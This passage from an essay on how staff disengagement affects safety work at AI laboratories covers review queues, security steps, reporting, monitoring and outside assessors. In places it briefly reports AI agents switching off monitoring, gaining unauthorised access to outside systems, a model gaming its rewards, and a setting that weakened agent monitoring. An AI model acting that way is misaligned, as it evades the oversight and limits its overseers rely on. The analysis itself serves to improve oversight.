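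Neither letter measures how carefully someone reads the thirtieth transcript of the day. Vigilance research has found that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive for long periods. Committed employees may also be affected more when things go wrong. In the nursing study, the people who identified most with their colleagues seemed to suffer most after adverse events, and a researcher who joined to make AI safer might react similarly when managers ignore a warning.

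A laboratory shouldn't use the public names to check whether signatories catch more planted faults than their colleagues, because staff would then have to wonder whether signing the next letter would bring extra scrutiny of their work.

### Committed people cause harm too

Raising engagement could make a laboratory less safe in some respects if it makes problems like these more common. An employee worried about an unreleased model may give a confidential document to a journalist. A researcher who believes her experiment will make AI safer may decide the approval process doesn't apply to something so important. Enthusiastic people also stay late and review code when too tired to understand it.

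The evidence on overwork is mixed. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior and safety outcomes* (2012), another meta-analysis, looked separately at "challenge" stressors, which are demands such as a heavy workload that people may also see as a chance to achieve something. These stressors had almost no relationship with following safety rules or with injuries, but they were weakly associated with less voluntary safety activity and more near misses. Overworked staff may therefore keep following the rules but do less of the safety work that is optional. Bronkhorst's finding about work pressure is less reassuring.

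Disengagement may still add risk even though committed people also cause harm. To find out, a laboratory has to compare how often each group causes each kind of harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 engaged engineers miss 20 serious faults a year and break security rules eight times, mostly by taking data home to finish an experiment, while 100 disengaged engineers miss 40 faults and break the rules twice. Greater engagement would then halve the missed faults but quadruple the security breaches. A laboratory should therefore measure performance on each duty separately and not treat a high engagement score as proof of safety.

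### Technical safeguards

A laboratory can also reduce its dependence on staff attention. If a system prevents people from copying model weights to a laptop, it matters less whether they are paying attention. This is probably the strongest objection, because it holds even if disengagement makes people careless.

How much risk disengagement adds depends on whether a person has to act after a system detects a problem. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of an AI agent's attempts to leave its test environment. If the monitor blocks those attempts automatically, it stops 95 per cent of them regardless of how engaged the staff are. If it only raises an alarm, the laboratory stops 85.5 per cent of attempts when staff act on 90 per cent of alarms, and 57 per cent when they act on 60 per cent.

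Even an automatic block needs people to update it for new models, test it, and decide who may switch it off. Because agents may switch off the monitoring, as some did at OpenAI, the laboratory also needs someone to notice when the alarms stop. The absence of alarms may be harder to notice than an alarm, especially for someone who has seen the system work every day for a year.

Some work is also hard to automate. A system can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but people still have to decide whether the tests were good enough and whether the results justify a launch. Technical safeguards should therefore reduce the effect of disengagement most in controlling access to model weights and least in launch decisions.

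### The case for each duty

Disengagement plausibly weakens safety review, but the effect may be modest. The closest evidence is the correlation between engagement and errors in health care. Suppose engaged reviewers catch 80 per cent of 20 harmful changes and miss four. If a fifth of the reviewers were disengaged and caught only 70 per cent, the laboratory would miss 4.4 on average. Four of those would be missed even if every reviewer were engaged, so better tests or a second reviewer might help more. The effect would be larger if the disengaged reviewers all worked on the same high-risk task, because they would miss six if they reviewed all 20 changes.

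Reporting probably depends on engagement at least as much as review does, because much of it is voluntary. In *Safety through engaged workers*, Homann, Limbert and colleagues connect engagement with Safety-II, an approach to workplace safety that relies on workers to volunteer information and discuss how they do their work. The link between exhaustion and unreported injuries in health care also supports the claim, as does the small drop in participation among people under pressure. But the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly set aside came from committed staff, so ignoring such people may lose a laboratory more reports than disengagement does.

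Studies that count errors from staff reports may also understate the link between disengagement and errors, because disengaged staff could report a smaller share of the errors they make. If an engaged team made 100 errors and reported 60 per cent of them, and a disengaged team made 120 and reported 50 per cent, both would have 60 recorded errors.

The evidence is weaker for everyday security because most of the research is about what people intend to do. Nobody has shown that engaged laboratory staff install updates sooner or remove old permissions faster. Enthusiasm could also encourage some breaches, such as taking data home.

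There is almost no evidence linking disengagement to deliberate harm. Gallup's 28 per cent difference in shrinkage is the closest measure of dishonesty, but shops lose stock to customers as well as staff, and stealing from a shop is very different from giving model weights to a foreign government. The Carnegie Mellon surveys did not test disengagement. Because deliberate harm is so rare, nearly everyone a laboratory flagged as disengaged would be innocent. Laboratories could reasonably improve engagement for the sake of review and reporting, and treat any reduction in deliberate harm as a possible bonus.

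### A study that could settle the question

To settle whether disengagement causes worse review, researchers would have to change working conditions and see what happened. Better surveys of the same kind would not be enough. Existing trials of safety programmes offer little guidance. In a summary, the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York says that programmes aimed at workers' behaviour were associated with fewer accidents, but warns that the studies were of poor quality.

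A good design would introduce a change to different teams at different times, in random order. Suppose 24 teams of eight reviewers take part for 15 months. Nothing changes in the first quarter. Six teams get the change at the start of the second quarter, and six more at the start of each later quarter. In the three middle quarters, researchers can compare teams that have the change with teams still waiting for it. If a new model makes everyone's work harder in the third quarter, both groups should be affected. Every team also gets the change eventually, which makes it easier to persuade managers to take part.

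An outside surveyor would measure engagement every quarter and keep the individual answers. Other people would run seeded-fault tests without knowing the survey results or which teams had changed, because a researcher who expects happier teams to do better might unintentionally give them easier faults.

The study would need to test two changes. The first would cut each reviewer's queue by a third. The second would keep the queue the same, but managers would tell reviewers what happened to the faults they found and give them more say in how they organise their work. If only the shorter queue helped, lack of time would be the more likely problem. If the second change also helped, loss of interest would become a more plausible cause.

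| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Engagement rises, then reviewers catch more faults with the same queue | Engagement improves review |
| Reviewers catch more faults but engagement stays the same | The change helps directly, for example by giving them more time |
| Engagement rises but reviewers catch no more faults | Engagement matters little for this kind of review |
| Engagement falls after incidents, with no earlier decline | Incidents reduce engagement |

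Even the first result would not be conclusive, because feedback about past faults might teach reviewers what to look for as well as making them more interested. Researchers could reduce this problem by planting kinds of fault that the feedback had not covered. They could also give every team the same instructions and the same time per item in some sessions, although people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested.

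If reviewers missed each fault independently, researchers would need about 290 planted faults before the change and 290 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70 to 80 per cent. But members of a team tend to miss similar things. With 30 faults per team in each period and a correlation of 0.05 between results within a team, researchers would need about 700 faults in each period, and therefore about 24 teams. The staggered timing would probably require somewhat more teams, and testing both kinds of change would take about twice as many, so several laboratories would probably have to take part.

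The burden on each reviewer would be small. Twenty-four teams would see 1,440 planted faults, or between seven and eight per person over 15 months. If one item in 20 contained a planted fault and the rest came from real review work, faults would stay fairly rare and each reviewer would need to handle only 150 items in that time.

Researchers could use the same schedule to study reporting by planting harmless anomalies, and to study everyday security by measuring how long people take to install updates. Deliberate harm would be too rare to study this way. Even if all 192 reviewers were disengaged, and disengaged people caused serious deliberate harm at a rate of 1 in 2,000 a year, researchers would expect only 0.12 cases during the study.

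## Choosing a response

A trial like that would take more than a year, and a laboratory whose reviewers are missing faults can't wait that long. It can still fix any problems its own measurements show. For example, if reviewers have too little time, they need a shorter queue whether or not they have also lost interest in the work.

### When reviewers have too much to read

In spring 2026, Anthropic's teams were building training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) faster than the company could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these environments for roughly a month in April, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it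 flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

The freeze gave people time to check old work without new work arriving, but it did not solve everything. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, which left flawed ones in training. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. It has not said whether the reviewers were rushed, careless or used to false alarms.

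Few teams can stop for a month, but most could cap the queue, so that people who submit work have to wait when it is full. Reviewers also need hours in which they have no other duties. Since breaks restored attention in the vigilance experiments, reviewers should alternate between reading transcripts and other work during the day. Rotating people between teams every few months is harder to judge. A newcomer may notice something that everyone else has stopped seeing, but the team also loses someone who knew the system.

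Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop a launch, because finding a fault achieves little if nobody has to fix it. The lead reviewer could be allowed to delay a launch for two working days, after which a named executive could overrule them only in writing. Delays are expensive, but laboratories already accept some. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards.

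### When staff skip security steps

If people keep skipping a security step, the laboratory should first try to make the step unnecessary. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an engineer who forgets about the setting is still protected. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

Narrower access works in a similar way. Suppose 200 people have standing (non-expiring) access to a sensitive system, but each needs it on only 20 days a year. Permissions that expire after use would cut the exposure from 73,000 person-days a year to 4,000. But if people had to request access every morning, they would soon tire of asking and their managers would approve everything, so each request should cover a whole task and be quick to make.

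Changes on this scale need many engineers. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security effort that began in early April. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the production engineers there to security infrastructure in August, according to one unnamed person in the Reuters investigation that NDTV republished.

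Anthropic's effort began before that summer's incidents, while OpenAI's reported move came after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. We can't compare the sizes of the two efforts, because Anthropic gave a number of engineers and Reuters' source gave a share.

Anthropic set strict exit criteria for each team to meet before it returned to its earlier work, and most teams had met them by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date, which would let people leave with the work half done. But the effort missed model evaluation environments, especially those run by outside companies, and in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from one of them. Meeting exit criteria only shows that a team has finished the listed work. A laboratory should also check how reassigned engineers feel about the change, since someone who joined to build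 products may find months of cleaning up permissions dull.

### When people stop reporting

A laboratory can show staff that it answers reports by giving each one a named owner and a deadline for the first reply, such as five working days. Each month it can tell all staff how many reports it received, how many it answered and what changed as a result. It should start with old unanswered reports, because the people who wrote them have the most reason to think reporting is futile.

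People who are afraid also need protection. Someone outside the management chain could review any proposed dismissal of an employee who had raised a safety concern in the past year. This might not have prevented OpenAI's dismissals in October, but it would have given the remaining staff more reason to trust the decision.

Bonuses are less promising. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) includes financial rewards for compliance among its remedies for staff who withhold information from reviewers, but in the research on security policies, rewards had almost no relationship with compliance. A bonus for each report would also attract trivial reports, and a bonus for having few incidents would encourage people to hide them.

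### When the risk of deliberate harm rises

The laboratory should start with access here too, because removing an unnecessary permission works whatever the person's motive. For the most dangerous actions, such as copying model weights or switching off monitoring, it can require two-person approval, meaning a second authorised person has to agree first.

This protection also depends on approvers reading the requests. Suppose 3 of 10 approvers agree to everything without reading it. An insider who can choose the approver will pick one of those three and succeed every time. If the system assigns approvers at random and the other seven would refuse, the insider succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. The laboratory can adapt the seeded-fault test by sending approvers a few harmless requests that they should reject.

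Staff under strain should have confidential help with debt, illness or conflict at work, and a manager who can reduce their workload. This support is worth providing even if none of them would ever have harmed the company.

### Positive deterrence

Insider-risk specialists use the term "positive deterrence" for workplace practices that make employees want to act in their employer's interest, such as fair pay and promotion, clear expectations, flexible hours, supportive supervisors and help with personal problems. These practices are meant to work alongside access limits and monitoring, and should reduce risk by making staff feel supported, so that fewer people develop a grievance.

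The direct evidence that support for staff reduces misbehaviour is weak, because the 2016 Carnegie Mellon survey was small and could not show such an effect. Wider research links support to greater commitment and less cynicism, which are useful in themselves. A trial showing that support prevents theft or sabotage would be much more convincing, but these events are too rare for one laboratory to run such a trial.

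Positive deterrence would also do less to deter insiders motivated mainly by money or ideology, who made up about two-thirds of CPNI's British cases. I would adopt it mainly because it might improve review and reporting, and I would keep every control over model weights as strict as before.

It is also a reason to introduce controls fairly. A laboratory that punishes security breaches can offer a confidential way to appeal, and its investigators can look for innocent explanations as thoroughly as they look for evidence of guilt.

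### Monitoring can backfire

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies in which monitored people behaved worse, which counts against more surveillance, the obvious alternative to positive deterrence. Their academic version, *Stripped of agency* (2023), appeared in the Journal of Management.

In the first study, a survey of more than 100 employees across the United States, monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This correlation doesn't show that monitoring caused the behavior, because employers may choose to monitor workplaces where people already break the rules.

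The second study was an experiment with another 200 employees, who completed a series of tasks. The researchers told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who thought they were being monitored were more likely to cheat. They were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for what they do.

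The article for managers does not give the size of the difference in cheating between the monitored group and the others, and a study of this size could not measure it precisely. If 45 of 100 monitored people and 30 of 100 others had cheated, for instance, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. Cheating on a short task is also very different from stealing model weights, for which someone could lose their career and their freedom.

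The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored people cheated less when they felt fairly treated. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can deter specific behaviour, such as theft by restaurant workers. This agrees with the security research, in which staff were more likely to comply if they thought a breach would be detected.

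A laboratory should monitor its sensitive systems closely and its staff's general activity very little. It has good reason to log each time someone copies the model weights. Taking screenshots of a researcher's desktop every ten minutes would add little protection, and could make an honest researcher feel less responsible for following the rules. The laboratory should tell staff what it records and why, and let them challenge mistaken alerts.

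### Limits on using staff data

If a laboratory used engagement or burnout scores to choose whom to investigate, nearly everyone it picked would be innocent, and it might also break the law.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking current employees questions likely to reveal a disability, unless the questions are job-related and necessary for the business. Employers must also keep medical information confidential. A general question about enthusiasm is unlikely to violate the Act, but a burnout questionnaire that records names might, depending on what it asks and how the company uses the answers.

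European and British data-protection law specially protects health information and restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose. Consent is a weak basis for using such data, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. A company that collected survey answers to improve working conditions would find it very hard to justify using them in a security investigation.

The EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidance, the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not from the content of written text. Software that scores staff messages for anger could fall outside the ban but still breach data-protection law. A laboratory would need legal advice for each country where it has staff.

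A simpler ethical rule can be to investigate what people do and leave out their mood and health. Suppose an engineer tells a workplace counsellor that he is depressed and in debt. The counsellor should help him, and the insider-risk team should not hear about it unless he poses a serious and specific danger. If he copies 5,000 files he doesn't need, the team can investigate the copying as it would for anyone else. Staff who expect to lose their access if they ask for help will stop asking, and the laboratory will be less able to help them.

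### Outside assessors

Managers have an interest in believing that the response they chose worked, which is one reason to involve outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides what such assessors can use into infrastructure, personnel and documents. Assessors might test a monitoring system themselves, interview the people who run it, and compare what they find with the company's incident log.

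In the first pilot, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored, a flaw that would have been very hard to spot from outside. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account does not mention checking whether staff escalated and reviewed alerts properly. An assessor interested in disengagement would need to examine how staff handle alerts most closely.

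METR's access to Anthropic has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

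Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one, the consulting firm Accenture, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its assessment and already runs a joint business group with the firm.

OpenAI's embedded assessments may reveal little about how carefully staff work, because they are mainly about models and technical safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement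 with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will select which staff Apollo can speak to, and Transluce can use only the researchers, models and documents the company has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics make similar points. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages.

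OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme does not give them the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

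Assessors may not hear the truth even with free access. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues add that staff may move sensitive conversations to channels the assessors can't see, and that a predictable schedule gives the company time to prepare.

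Private interviews with randomly chosen staff would help bring concerns to light. If 20 people in a department of 100 have a serious concern, ten random interviews would include at least one of them about 90 per cent of the time. If half of the 20 would keep quiet even in private, the chance of hearing the concern falls to about 67 per cent. The chance could be zero if the company chooses the ten people to interview.

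### A review team in decline

Suppose a team of eight reviews transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. Between spring and autumn, its average engagement score falls from 4.1 to 3.5, its average reading time falls from 30 to 15 minutes per transcript, and its quarterly incident reports fall from 15 to 5. With only eight people, the drop in the engagement score could easily be chance, so the laboratory should not act on the score alone, even though the three declines together look like disengagement.

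Workload is the first thing to check because the records already exist. The team read 160 transcripts a week in spring and 320 a week in autumn, spending 80 hours a week in both periods. Since reading time hasn't fallen, overload is the more likely explanation. Reduced effort would have been more plausible if the queue had stayed at 160 and the hours had fallen to 40.

Next, someone outside the team plants 60 faults among the 1,280 transcripts of the following four weeks, and the reviewers catch 39 of them (65 per cent). Meanwhile, another person searches the system logs and finds 30 incidents in the spring quarter and 28 in the autumn quarter. Staff reported half of the spring incidents but only 18 per cent of the autumn ones, so the fall in reports does not mean the models are behaving better. An outside interviewer then learns that several reports made in the summer never got a reply.

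Reviewing 320 transcripts a week at 30 minutes each would take 160 hours. The laboratory removes 80 near-duplicates, borrows two trained reviewers, and gives all ten people 12 protected hours a week, which provides the 120 hours needed for the remaining 240 transcripts. The lead reviewer can delay a launch if the team hasn't finished. Every incident report gets an owner and a reply within five working days, starting with the forgotten ones. Until the next test, a second person independently reads the highest-risk transcripts, because the team has been missing a third of the faults.

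Before making these changes, the laboratory writes down what would count as failure after three months.

| Measure | Autumn | Failure after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 320 | More than 240 |
| Average reading time | 15 minutes | Less than 25 minutes |
| Planted faults caught | 39 of 60 | 42 or fewer of 60 |
| Logged incidents that staff reported | 18% | Less than a third |

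The second set of planted faults has to be about as hard as the first. If reviewers still caught 65 per cent on average, and each miss was independent of the others, they would score 42 or fewer about five times in six. If their true catch rate had risen to 85 per cent, they would almost never score that low. The laboratory counts 50 or more as success and runs another round for a score from 43 to 49.

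If the team is still reading more than 240 transcripts a week, the laboratory hasn't yet tried its plan and should enforce the cap. If the queue is shorter and reading time is back to 30 minutes but reviewers catch only 40 faults, lack of time was probably not the main cause. The laboratory should then check whether reviewers know what to look for and whether they still miss obvious faults after training. If both are true, disengagement becomes a stronger explanation, and the laboratory should next try giving reviewers better feedback and more say over their work.

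If review recovers and staff get prompt, useful replies but still report only 20 per cent of logged incidents, they may be missing the incidents or be afraid to report them. The laboratory should interview them privately before introducing another new form. If review and reporting both recover but the engagement score stays at 3.5, the laboratory should keep the new arrangements and ask the team what else is wrong, without treating its members as a security risk.
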